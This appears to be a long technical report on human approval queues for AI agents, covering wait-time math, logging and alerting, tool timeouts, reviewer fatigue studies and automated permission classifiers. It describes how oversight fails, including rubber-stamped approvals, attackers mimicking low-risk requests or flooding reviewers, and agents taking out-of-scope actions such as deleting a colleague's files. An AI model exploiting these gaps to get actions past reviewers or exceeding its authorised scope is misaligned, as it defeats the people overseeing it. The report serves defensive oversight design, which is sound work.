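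Rework also raises utilization, which can lengthen waits more than variability does. In the queue with three reviewers and 50 new requests an hour, suppose every review has a 10% chance of sending the request back for another review. The reviewers then face 50/0.9, or about 56, requests an hour, and the average wait per visit rises from 4.2 minutes to almost 12. If the chance were one in six, arrivals would reach 60 an hour and the queue would have no stable average wait.

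### Why a long queue makes checking less worthwhile

Reviewers can shorten a queue by checking less, and Bartolucci and Vivo show when that is the rational choice. Their reviewer glances at a draft, estimates the chance π that it contains an error, and picks the review time r that minimizes

θ × r + K × π × e^(−κ × r)

The first term is the cost of the reviewer's time, where θ measures how much an extra hour of review delays everyone else in the queue. The second is the expected loss from an error that slips through. K is the loss per error, and κ measures how quickly review finds errors. The best choice is to skip any draft whose risk is below

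π* = θ / (κ × K)

and to spend (1/κ) × ln(π/π*) hours on the rest. A longer queue raises θ, so more drafts go through unread and the others get less time.

Bartolucci and Vivo compare two teams that differ only in how often risky drafts arrive. The team that receives more of them has a utilization of 62%, compared with 50% for the other team, and the risk below which it skips review is 32.9% instead of 10.6%. It also spends less time on drafts it does review than the other team spends on drafts of the same risk. By the formula, a draft with a 30% chance of an error gets no review from the busier team and 31 minutes from the other, while a draft with a 50% chance gets 13 minutes instead of 46.

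This result describes which requests are worth checking and doesn't account for tired reviewers who miss errors unintentionally. It depends heavily on K. If the loss from an error were ten times as large, the threshold for the same θ would fall from 32.9% to 3.3%, although the extra checking would lengthen the queue and push θ back up. The rule is also a poor defence against an attacker, who can learn what a low-risk request looks like and imitate it. Bartolucci and Vivo suggest adding random checks in such settings.

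A team can avoid the pressure to skim by limiting the work it accepts. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for institutions that review AI output, caps total review time, for example at 100 hours a week. Work beyond the cap waits or is handled another way, so a surge doesn't reduce the time spent on each item. Managers can then see the delay in the backlog.

### Bursts, office hours and urgent requests

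Agents and reviewers break all of the Erlang formula's assumptions, which are that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that the number of reviewers stays constant, and that the reviewers all work equally fast and take requests in order of arrival.

Agents that start together often finish together, so their review requests can arrive in bursts. If 50 requests arrive at the start of every hour instead of at random, and each of the three reviewers takes exactly three minutes per request, the average wait is 23.5 minutes. The formula gives 4.2 minutes for the same hourly rate. For moderate bursts, Bartolucci and Vivo replace the 1 in (1 + v)/2 with a measure of how irregular the arrivals are. If that measure is 4 and v is 1, the wait is 2.5 times as long as with random arrivals.

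Many requests can also arrive at once because they share a cause. Wang and Rachev model a system that sends its riskiest decisions to people and whose reliability sometimes drops. They prove that the best policy sends fewer cases to people as the backlog grows, but more when the system becomes less reliable. These aims conflict when the backlog is long and reliability is low. Beyond a certain combination of arrivals and unreliability, no policy can keep decisions safe without the queue growing indefinitely. Suppose a faulty update raises arrivals in the three-reviewer example from 50 to 75 an hour for two hours. The backlog grows by 30 requests and then takes three hours to clear. If the requests that arrive in those two hours are also harder to judge, and each takes four minutes instead of three, the backlog grows by 60 and takes eight hours to clear.

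Arrivals can also depend on past work. In the simulation in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), escalations increase with the amount of work agents complete and with technical debt, the accumulated shortcuts that make code harder to change. Approval gates slow arrivals, because an agent that is waiting can't send more requests. If ten agents each stop at the gate, no more than ten requests can be waiting, so the formula's average of 17 at 57 arrivals is impossible. Agents that leave finished work for later review can keep adding requests while earlier ones wait.

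Office hours cause the largest errors. Suppose agents send 18 requests an hour day and night, and the three reviewers work from nine to five. They receive 432 requests a day and can handle 480, so utilization is 90%. Someone who spreads the 432 requests over eight working hours and applies the Erlang formula gets an average wait of 8 minutes. The backlog rule in *Flow-by-Flow* gives a more realistic picture. Counted in requests, it is

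next hour's backlog = max(0, backlog + arrivals − capacity)

By 9 a.m., 288 requests are waiting. The backlog then shrinks by 42 an hour and disappears shortly before 4 p.m. A request sent just after 5 p.m. waits 16 hours, and one sent at 9 a.m. waits almost five hours. The average wait is 7.6 hours, more than 50 times the formula's result. If the same three people worked one after another in eight-hour shifts, the average wait would fall to 27 minutes, although night shifts cost more and each reviewer would work alone.

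If reviewers take requests in order of arrival, an urgent request at 9 a.m. waits behind everything that arrived overnight. *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013) gives waiting times for queues that serve urgent requests first. Adapting its results to three reviewers who receive 57 requests an hour, a tenth of them urgent, gives an average wait of one minute for urgent requests and 20 minutes for the others, compared with 18 minutes for all requests in order of arrival. The others wait only slightly longer as long as few requests count as urgent. If agents can mark their own requests as urgent and do so for half of them, the others wait 35 minutes on average, so the team should base urgency on the type of action and its deadline.

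## Detecting delayed and unattended approvals

Queueing formulas predict how long requests should wait for a reviewer. To measure the actual waits, a team has to record what happens to every request, because a log of decisions alone would omit the forgotten ones.

### Seven events to record

The table lists the events in the life of an approval request, such as the coding agent's request to push its fix.

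| Event | When the system records it | What a gap can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Created | The agent's program stores the request | An action with no request bypassed the gate |
| Delivered | The request reaches a reviewer's inbox or work list | A request without a delivery means a lost notification |
| Opened | A signed-in reviewer opens the request | Deliveries without openings suggest that nobody is working on the queue |
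| Decided | A reviewer approves or rejects the request | A decision without an opening may have come from software |
| Expired | The time limit passes without a decision | A request past its limit with no expiry has a broken timeout |
| Cancelled | The agent or its operator withdraws the request | A stopped agent with no cancellation leaves a useless request in the queue |
| Executed | The approved action takes effect | An approval without an execution may never have reached the agent |

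Suppose the agent creates its request at 4:50 p.m. on Monday, and a reviewer opens it at 9:12 a.m. on Tuesday and approves it at 9:15. The waiting time is 16 hours and 22 minutes, and the reading time is 3 minutes. Across many requests, the same events give the main measures of a queue:

queue length = created − decided − expired − cancelled

age of the oldest item = time now − creation time of the oldest open request

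waiting time = time opened − time created

reading time = time decided − time opened

completion rate = requests that a person decided / requests created in the same period

expiry rate = requests that expired / requests created in the same period

Monitoring should report percentiles of waiting time as well as the average. The 95th percentile, for example, is the time within which 95% of requests get a reviewer. Measured reading time is an upper limit on the time a reviewer actually spends reading, since they may leave a request open over lunch.

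*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends tracking the age of the approval queue, approvals per hour and the time reviewers spend on each request. AWS advises teams to log when they notified a reviewer and when the reviewer responded. With only those two times, a team can't tell a reviewer who never saw a request from one who spent all day on it, so it also needs to log when the reviewer opened the request.

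### Why a stalled queue can look fast

Suppose agents create 100 approval requests. Reviewers decide 95 of them in 5 minutes each, and the other 5 have been waiting for two days. A dashboard that measures only completed requests shows an average, 95th percentile and 99th percentile of 5 minutes, because the 5 stalled requests have no completion time to include.

Using their current ages gives a minimum for the true average:

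(95 × 5 + 5 × 2,880) / 100 = 149 minutes

The real figure will be higher because those requests are still waiting. If a reviewer clears them, the dashboard's average jumps from 5 minutes to about two and a half hours, so clearing the backlog makes the queue appear to get worse.

The simplest remedy is to show the age of the oldest open request next to the average. Another is to group requests by when agents created them and ask what share had a decision within, say, an hour. For requests less than an hour old, the answer isn't known yet. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients who are still alive when a study ends, can use these unfinished cases too. Its standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, multiplies the chances of remaining undecided through each successive interval:

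share still undecided = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Here n is the number of requests still open and under observation at the start of an interval, and d is the number that reviewers decide during it. Take another 100 requests. Reviewers decide 50 within half an hour. Of the remaining 50, 30 are only half an hour old now, so nobody can tell how long they will take. The other 20 are older, and reviewers decided 10 of them in their second half hour. The estimated share still undecided after an hour is

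(1 − 50/100) × (1 − 10/20) = 25%

Counting only completed requests would give 0%. Leaving out the 30 young requests would give 10 out of 70, or 14%, and counting them all as late would give 40%.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that newer requests will be decided at the same rate as older ones were at the same age. This assumption fails if the newest requests come from an unusually difficult batch, or if all the reviewers have just gone home. Cancellations can also bias the estimate when people withdraw requests because they are tired of waiting. A request that expires should count as undecided at its deadline, not as a completion.

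### Alerts for four faults

Consider again the three reviewers who receive 50 requests an hour and can each finish 20. A starting set of alerts for their queue might be:

| Fault | Alert | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Surge in arrivals | At least 72 requests in an hour | Whether one agent sent most of them |
| Drop in completions | No human decision for ten minutes while requests wait | Whether reviewers can open the approval page |
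| Item near its deadline | The forecast decision time is later than the deadline | Whether a reviewer can take it now |
| No active owner | No assigned reviewer has signed in this shift | Who should be on duty |

If requests arrive independently, 72 is about three standard deviations above the usual 50. A team whose requests come in bursts would need a higher limit based on its own records.

The alert on completions has to account for the number of reviewers working. When all three are busy, they finish about one request a minute, and under the usual queueing assumptions a gap of ten minutes would happen by chance in fewer than one in 20,000 ten-minute periods. With one reviewer at night, the chance is about 3.6%, so the same alert would go off regularly.

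An alert for a missing owner can fire while the queue is still empty. It should go to a manager or to the team that runs the agents, because an alert sent to the queue's own reviewers would also go unattended.

tianpan.co's *The Approval Queue Nobody Drains* describes such a queue. Three weeks after a team added an approval gate, a customer complained about a task that had been "in progress" since the previous Tuesday. The request was in a queue that nobody was watching, and no alarm had gone off. The post names no company and gives no records, so this is a practitioner's anecdote, not a documented incident.

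The same post explains why a team needs to monitor both the length of the queue and the age of its requests. An alert on length alone would miss two requests that have each waited eight hours because the reviewer is on vacation. By contrast, forty requests can all be under ten minutes old because a batch has just arrived.

Queues can go unattended whether the workers are programs or people. In AWS Step Functions, a service that runs multi-step workflows, some tasks wait for a separate worker program to collect them. AWS says a task stuck at the "scheduled" stage is a sign of too few workers or a fault among them, and it recommends an alarm on the time between scheduling and start. For an approval, the equivalent measure is the time between the request's delivery and a reviewer opening it.

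### Working hours, risk and reviewer group

If an agent creates a request at 4:55 p.m. on Friday and a nine-to-five reviewer answers at 9:10 a.m. on Monday, the request has taken more than 64 hours but only 15 working minutes. Working time is a fairer measure of whether the reviewer was slow, but deadlines should use elapsed time because a thief with a stolen key can keep spending over the weekend. A team should record both. An alert about a stolen key should go out immediately, even if alerts about low-risk code changes wait for working hours.

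Combined figures can hide a problem in a small group. Suppose a team handles 950 low-risk requests and 50 high-risk ones, and 20 are late, all of them high-risk. The combined rate is 2%, but 40% of the high-risk requests are late. Combined figures can also hide that a small security team has stopped answering when a large group of code reviewers is keeping up.

Splitting the data leaves some groups with too few requests for useful percentiles. If a security team gets ten requests a week, its 95th percentile approval time is close to the time of its slowest request. Alerting on every request older than a fixed limit works better for such a queue.

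### Forecasting missed deadlines and service targets

An alert fifteen minutes before a deadline may come too late if the reviewer is in a meeting. A forecast can give more warning. For a queue that reviewers work through in order,

expected time to decision = (requests ahead + 1) / decisions per hour

Suppose a new request has 40 others ahead of it, the team decides 20 an hour, and the deadline is in two and a half hours. The expected time to a decision is 41/20 hours, or just over two hours, which is within the deadline. But if decisions come at random, the team will make an average of 50 in the time available, with a standard deviation of about 7. There is roughly a 9% chance that it will make 40 or fewer and the new request will miss its deadline. For a large payment, that may be enough reason to move the request forward.

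The forecast must also account for the reviewers' schedule. If they go home in an hour, they will decide only about 20 requests before they leave, and this one will almost certainly miss its deadline. The system can send an alert as soon as the agent creates the request.

Single deadlines don't show whether the service as a whole is deteriorating. For that, a team can set a target, such as 95% of requests decided within an hour, and measure how fast it is using up the 5% it allows to be late. Engineers who run online services call this the burn rate:

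burn rate = share of requests that are late / share allowed to be late

With 400 requests a day and 20 working days a month, the target allows 400 late requests a month. If 30% of recent requests are late, the burn rate is 6, and the month's allowance will run out in a little over three working days. One useful rule is to alert only when the burn rate is above 6 over both the past four hours and the past half hour. The longer period filters out brief delays, and the shorter one ends the alert soon after the queue recovers.

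A request has to count as late once it is an hour old, even if no one has answered it. Otherwise, a queue whose reviewers have stopped working has no late decisions and a burn rate of zero. The team also needs a maximum age for requests, because a percentage target doesn't limit how long the slowest ones wait. The 95 quick decisions and 5 stalled requests in the earlier example meet the 95% target exactly, and would still meet it if the five waited for a year.

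Published targets may not suit a particular team, and may even be inconsistent with each other. tianpan.co's *The Human Review Queue Is Your P0 SLA*, another practitioner's post, suggests deciding 95% of critical requests within 15 minutes and keeping the queue below 50 requests per reviewer. At the four-minute average review time it uses, 50 requests would take a reviewer more than three hours, so a queue within the length limit could far exceed the time limit unless reviewers handle critical requests first. If all requests had to meet the 15-minute target, a limit of three or four per reviewer would fit it better.

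### Test requests

When real requests are too rare to test a queue, a team can send a harmless test request through the same program, message service and approval page. The request could be to write a line to a test log. If the reviewer approves it and the line appears, every stage works. If not, the last recorded event shows where the request stopped.

A server check covers much less. The agent-review feature in Apache Airflow, an open-source program for scheduling workflows, has a health check that returns "ok" when its server is running. Apache Airflow's *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) review for agents* warns that if a team upgrades the programs that do the work before the server that receives the answers, a task can start waiting and never resume, even after the reviewer responds. The health check could miss this fault, but a test request would show it as a decision without an execution.

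A second test request should go unanswered on purpose, to check that it expires and reaches the backup reviewer. This test has to run on the real system. According to Apache Airflow's *HITLOperator (Human-in-the-loop)*, the local test command doesn't run the scheduler that enforces response time limits, so an unanswered request waits indefinitely.

Each test request takes a reviewer's time, so a program can answer most of them from a test account and leave perhaps one a day to a person. The team should label test requests clearly, because they check whether requests reach reviewers, not whether reviewers notice errors. The team should also leave them out of its figures, since quick answers to test requests would make the queue look faster than it is.

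### Waiting and timeouts in two tools

Airflow has a task type for approvals. In Step Functions, the workflow can send out a token that identifies the paused step and wait until another program returns the token with the reviewer's answer. Neither tool sets a short time limit by default.

| | Airflow approval task | Step Functions callback |
|---|---|---|
| Longest wait with no limit set | Indefinite | Until the workflow is a year old |
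| Setting that limits the wait | Response timeout | Heartbeat or task timeout |
| What happens at the limit | The task takes its default answer, or fails if it has none | The step fails, and the workflow can send the request to someone else |

The one-year limit comes from AWS's *Discover service integration patterns in Step Functions*, which also gives an example of a shorter limit, a ten-minute heartbeat timeout. A heartbeat is a signal that work is continuing, and the step fails if none arrives in time. A person reading a request sends no heartbeats, so the timeout acts as a deadline. If the approval software sends them automatically, they show only that the software is running. AWS's *send-task-heartbeat* explains that each heartbeat resets the heartbeat clock, but the overall task timeout is a separate limit. An approval step with automatic heartbeats therefore needs a task timeout as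 well.

According to kaxil, a developer who proposed a redesign, each approval waiting in Airflow used to occupy a slot in a background process called the triggerer, so a single approval could keep that process running for days. Since version 3.3, the task waits in a separate state called "awaiting input" and occupies neither the triggerer nor a worker. A team can count the tasks in that state or query Airflow for all unanswered requests.

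In Airflow, a timeout can look like a person's decision. When an approval request times out, the source code for versions 3.1 and 3.2 (Apache Airflow, *Source code for airflow.providers.standard.triggers.hitl*) saves the default as the response, with a flag for the timeout and no name for the responder. The task's final result omits the flag but keeps the empty name, so a dashboard has to check for the empty name. Success rates don't reveal these timeouts either, because if the default is "Reject", an expired approval task counts as successful and Airflow skips the tasks that depend on it.

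Monitoring should include a separate check of the default answer. In Apache Airflow's code, a related task type that asks a person to enter information defaults to "OK". If such a task has a time limit and no other default, the workflow continues when the time runs out, as if somebody had pressed the button.

Time limits can also interfere with each other. Apache Airflow's *fix(providers/standard): add response_timeout to HITLOperator to prevent race with execution_timeout* describes a fault in which the general limit on task running time could stop an approval task before it began to wait for a response. According to Apache Airflow's *Package apache-airflow-providers-standard*, developers fixed this on March 24, 2026, by giving the human response its own limit.

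When a reviewer can ask an agent to revise its output, Airflow's time limit covers all rounds together, including the agent's work. If the limit is four hours and the agent takes 20 minutes for each of four revisions, that leaves the reviewer 2 hours and 40 minutes in total. In the older versions 3.1 and 3.2, this type of review occupies a worker the whole time.

### Lost notifications and automatic clicks

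Airflow saves an approval request before it notifies anyone, so a request can exist without any reviewer knowing about it. A program can find unannounced requests by searching every few minutes for those with a creation time but no delivery time. It should resend the notification under the same request ID so the reviewer doesn't see a second request.

Even a delivered request may have no available reviewer. Airflow lets a developer limit who may answer a request to a list of named people, and if they have all left the company, no one can answer it. Comparing that list with active accounts would reveal the problem before the request expires.

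Email creates the opposite problem, where a request is answered without anyone having read it. Atlassian's *Prevent automatic Approval/Decline due to email security scanner link clicks* reports that some customers' security scanners approved or declined requests by opening the links in approval emails. This happened when the customers let approvers use the links without signing in. The University of Oxford's *URLs in email opened in transit* says that the university's mail security system may open links to check them and that there is no way to prevent this.

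A sample design for Step Functions, Serverless Land's *Human in the Loop (AWS CDK)*, also uses one-click approve and reject links. If a mail scanner followed both links, the first one it opened could decide the request. Such a decision typically arrives within seconds of the email's delivery, with no signed-in reviewer, and often comes from the scanner's network address. The links should instead lead to a page where the reviewer signs in and confirms the decision.

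### Duplicate requests after a retry

If an agent's program crashes while waiting for approval of an action, such as a refund, it may restart and request approval again. A reviewer who approves both requests could authorise two refunds. To prevent this, the program can build an ID from the task, the action and its details, and reuse any open request with that ID. The ID should also distinguish intended repeats, such as two real refunds of the same amount.

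Step Functions creates a new token when a step times out. If the workflow then retries the step, the old email may still be in the reviewer's inbox with a token that no longer works. Responding to that email produces an error, which AWS's *SendTaskSuccess* defines as an expired token or a task that has already closed. The approval page should tell the reviewer that the request is out of date. If it hides the error, the reviewer believes the work is done while the new request waits.

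Duplicate messages can also cause a second answer. In *What happens if I call SendTaskSuccess multiple times for the same task?*, a question on AWS's forum, a developer pointed out that AWS's notification service may deliver a message twice. An AWS expert replied that the second answer fails. This protects the workflow, but the error doesn't prove that the first answer failed. The fault report *Call StepFunction SendTaskSuccess once then got* describes a single call that returned such an error although the step succeeded. A program should therefore check the workflow's history before asking the reviewer again.

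A token can also go out of date while a person is working. *Recommended approach to prevent failure with step function send task success failure*, a report on the same forum, describes a team's software that replaced its token every 24 hours. A deployment could shut down the machine that did this, leaving an old token in storage, and the log would then show a decision but no execution.

In Airflow, retrying an agent review can repeat questions that the reviewer has already answered. In versions 3.1 and 3.2, the reviewer has to go through every round again. Since version 3.3, an optional setting saves the reviewer's requests for changes, so a retry can apply them and resume at the first unanswered round. Without that setting, a retry also runs the agent's tools again, which could repeat their effects. Counting the repeated requests would overstate the reviewers' workload, so a team should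 record the attempt number and count each original request once.

### Approvals for something that has changed

Suppose a reviewer approves the coding agent's push at 10:00, and the agent edits the fix at 10:05 and pushes it at 10:10. The log contains a valid approval, but the reviewer never saw the code that the agent pushed.

The approval record should include a digest, a short code that a program calculates from the content and that changes if the content does. Just before the push, the program recalculates the digest and asks for a new approval if it differs. Airflow does this for saved feedback. If a retry produces different output from what the reviewer read, Airflow discards the later feedback and asks again from that round.

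An approval can also become outdated even if the request hasn't changed. An $80 refund may be right when a reviewer approves it at noon but wrong by evening because another agent has already paid it. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authorisation at the time of each privileged action, especially after delays and retries. For the refund, the program should save the order's version number with the approval and refuse to pay if that number has changed.

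The check has to cover the facts the decision depends on, but not everything in the database. If any new order cancelled every pending approval, reviewers would have to approve the same refunds repeatedly. The check and the payment also have to happen as one operation, like the check and deduction on a shared budget.

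## Checking that reviewers still pay attention

An approval is worthless if the reviewer never read the request, even if it arrives on time and matches the exact code that the agent pushes. Queue measures don't show whether reviewers read the requests. Suppose the three reviewers who receive 50 requests an hour stop reading and click "approve" after ten seconds instead of three minutes. Their utilization falls from 83% to about 5%, waits almost disappear and no request expires, which looks like an improvement to a manager who watches only the queue.

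Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". People tend to overstate their own care, so the respondents are probably less careful than they reported.

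### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's August 2026 figure is that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Users reject 39% of the task plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Anthropic interprets this difference as a sign that approving prompts has become a habit. But users may reject a safe plan because they prefer another design, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of judgement.

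A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because only the text had changed. Anthropic also ran the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode on the same commands.

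| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat. Anthropic gives the 800, the 6 and the totals of 143 and 937, and the other cells follow by subtraction.

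Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17% to 5% compares different people. If the fastest clickers were also the ones who reached 50 prompts, part of the drop reflects who they were rather than fatigue. Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, because testers missed about 83% of the commands even early on. Regular breaks might at best bring a tired reviewer back to the early 17% catch rate.

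The testers may have been less careful than developers on a live product because they had no code of their own at risk, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. The study is therefore strong evidence that people often approve without reading, but weaker evidence of how often this happens at work. The 89% is also hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, since a classifier that blocked everything would catch 100%. In the earlier post, Anthropic reported that a previous version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by its employees.

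### Why a high approval rate proves little

Most requests are safe, so even a careful reviewer approves nearly all of them. Take two reviewers who each receive 1,000 requests, 10 of them bad:

| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests rejected | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Safe requests rejected | 20 of 990 | 29 of 990 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Miss rate | 0% | 90% |

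In general,

approval rate = (1 − b) × (1 − f) + b × m

where b is the share of requests that are bad, f is the share of safe requests that the reviewer wrongly rejects, and m is the miss rate, the share of bad requests that the reviewer approves. If 1% of requests are bad, a rise in the miss rate from 0% to 100% changes the approval rate by only one percentage point. A team needs other measures to tell the two reviewers apart.

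### Decision time, rejections and reversals

A reviewer who approves a 400-line code change in four seconds hasn't read it. But a slow decision isn't necessarily a careful one. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 agent requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file, which it has built from raw invoice rows. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt:

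| What the prompt showed | Median decision time | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 16.3 seconds | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact action | 23.4 seconds | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| The action, the user's restrictions and a full log | 38.6 seconds | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 33.2 seconds | 24.2% | 85.8% |

The fourth prompt stated that the file came from raw invoice rows. Volunteers who saw it decided faster than those who had to work this out from the log, and they approved fewer unsafe requests, though with 20 people per prompt the difference in approvals could be chance. A team that judged attention by time alone, counting slower reviews as more careful, would still have preferred the log.

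Elapsed time is even less reliable, because it includes time in the queue. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in 2025. From the earlier to the later half of each person's reviews, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of a reviewer's experience to the last. The researchers think reviewers spent less time reading while requests waited longer. However, the study did not measure code quality, and better code would also justify more approvals and fewer comments.

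Rejection rates are most useful for comparing reviewers who receive similar requests. If a system assigns requests at random and one reviewer rejects 6% while another rejects 0.5%, the difference is worth investigating, although either reviewer could be at fault. Setting a target rejection rate would be a mistake, since reviewers could meet it by rejecting safe requests.

A team can also count the approved actions that people later reversed. This is closer to actual harm, but it misses mistakes that nobody noticed or could undo. For example, an approval that leaked a password may never appear as a reversal because nobody can undo the leak. Reversals will also rise if the team improves its error reporting, even if reviewers are as careful as before, and some reversals only mean that plans changed.

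### Known-bad test items

A known-bad test item is a planted request that a reviewer should reject and that the system will never carry out. Because the team knows the right answer, it can measure the miss rate directly, as Anthropic did.

Reviewers' scores depend heavily on which items a team chooses to test them with. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. The 34 participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven on average. But they blocked only 12% of calls to an airport to confirm a flight, compared with 79% of public posts that the user was travelling. Some apparent misses may be reasonable, since many users would be glad of the call.

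Test items should also be rare, because people who often meet bad requests may look harder for them. Bad requests made up 39% of the actions in Yan's study and half of those in the study by Hossain and colleagues, which could be one reason participants in both studies did better than Anthropic's testers. The team can tell reviewers that it runs tests, but not when. It should also track how many safe requests each reviewer rejects, because someone who rejected everything would pass every test.

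The number of test items needed for an estimate within a margin E, with 95% confidence, is approximately

n = 1.96² × m × (1 − m) / E²

For a reviewer who misses about 20% of bad requests, a margin of 10 percentage points requires

n = 3.84 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.1² ≈ 62 items

At one item per working day, that takes about three months, and the reviewer's habits may change in the meantime. A margin of error of 5 percentage points requires 246 items, or about a year. Smaller tests give only rough estimates. If a reviewer misses 4 of 20 items, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 42%. A reviewer who catches all 20 could still have a miss rate of almost 14%, and showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% requires 59 catches in a row.

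A team of ten can collect 100 results in two weeks, enough to estimate its average miss rate within about 8 points if that rate is near 20%. But one reviewer could miss everything without this being clear from the average. Measuring fatigue takes more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the catch rate from 17% to 5%, a team needs just over 100 items from early in sessions and as many from late in them.

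### A model of tired reviewers

If reviewers' attention runs out, they might catch more bad requests when they receive fewer requests overall. Turan (2026) explores this idea in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using a simulation based on 125 agent actions, such as installing a package or deploying code. Turan labelled 42 of them as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Three simulated reviewers, each a language model with a different attitude to risk, also labelled them. Their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.52. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions as safe, compared with 45 for the cautious one.

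In the simulation, software scores each action for risk and sends those above a threshold to a person. After n reviews, that person's chance of catching a risky action is

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

where C is the number of reviews a person can do before tiring. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th review, half of the risky actions at the 50th, and a fifth from the 65th on. Turan then varied the threshold to find the escalation rate, the share of actions sent to the reviewer, that let the fewest risky actions through:

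| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Risky actions that got through at the best rate | Risky actions that got through when the reviewer saw everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Full escalation does worse because safe requests use up the reviewer's attention before some of the risky ones arrive. Turan assumed the fatigue curve without testing people, and acknowledges that the result follows directly from this assumption. The percentages are also unsuitable as targets for a real team because two thirds of the actions were risky by Turan's labels, far more than in ordinary work. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers caught about 17% even early on.

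Yan's results show that reviewers who get fewer prompts can still approve a larger share of out-of-scope actions. A second group of 35 people set standing rules in advance, such as "always ask before spending money". They received 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions that reached them, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action individually. The study doesn't refute Turan's idea, because 18 prompts are too few to cause much fatigue and Yan recruited some of the second group separately.

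If real reviewers do tire in this way, an attacker could flood them with harmless requests to get a harmful one approved.

### The case for automated checks

The main argument for replacing routine prompts is that a classifier doesn't tire, and in Anthropic's study it caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among these, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have done different work in each. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the built-in default for interactive sessions on every plan by November.

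Automated checks do much worse when an action breaks a rule that nobody has stated. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the checkers in three coding agents on deliberately ambiguous tasks. For example, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the agent deletes a colleague's. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, Qwen Code's 28 of 35 and Codex's 78 of 84. The checkers also blocked 10% to 37% of authorized actions.

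Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the results of the agent's tools. When the researchers added the rules and submitted the same actions again, the checkers missed only 8% to 26% and blocked fewer authorized actions. When the agents themselves received the rules and repeated the tasks, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The study had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better. But it suggests people can help more by stating limits before the work starts than by approving each command.

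People and classifiers may also share blind spots. In Anthropic's study, testers rejected 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. Putting a tester behind the classifier would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. One cause is that both may see only the text of a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but can execute anything in the script. Even an attentive reviewer can't judge that command without opening the file.

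Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, instead propose checking what a command does. Their system, Caper, runs the command in an isolated workspace, records the effects and has a model decide whether to keep or undo them. On tasks with harmful code hidden inside an ordinary tool, harm occurred in 7.8% of cases with Caper and in 35% to 94% with six existing systems. Caper wrongly blocked 1% of matching harmless tasks. It can't undo an email or a payment, so it cuts off network access during the trial run. A report of the effects could also help human reviewers.

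Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells the agent, and it says that business customers who adopt auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. It also designed and paid for the study of human testers. The tests by Yang and colleagues address a different question, so they don't confirm or refute the 89%. But Anthropic also reported in its earlier post that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, and it called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully. It still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

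Responsibility becomes less clear when a classifier makes the decision. If it allows an agent to delete a customer database, the blame could fall on the developer who used auto mode, the administrator who made that mode the default or the vendor that trained the classifier. When a person approves an action, their name is at least in the log, but they may be blamed for a danger they had no realistic chance of spotting. A company could instead make one person responsible for the classifier's rules and regular testing.

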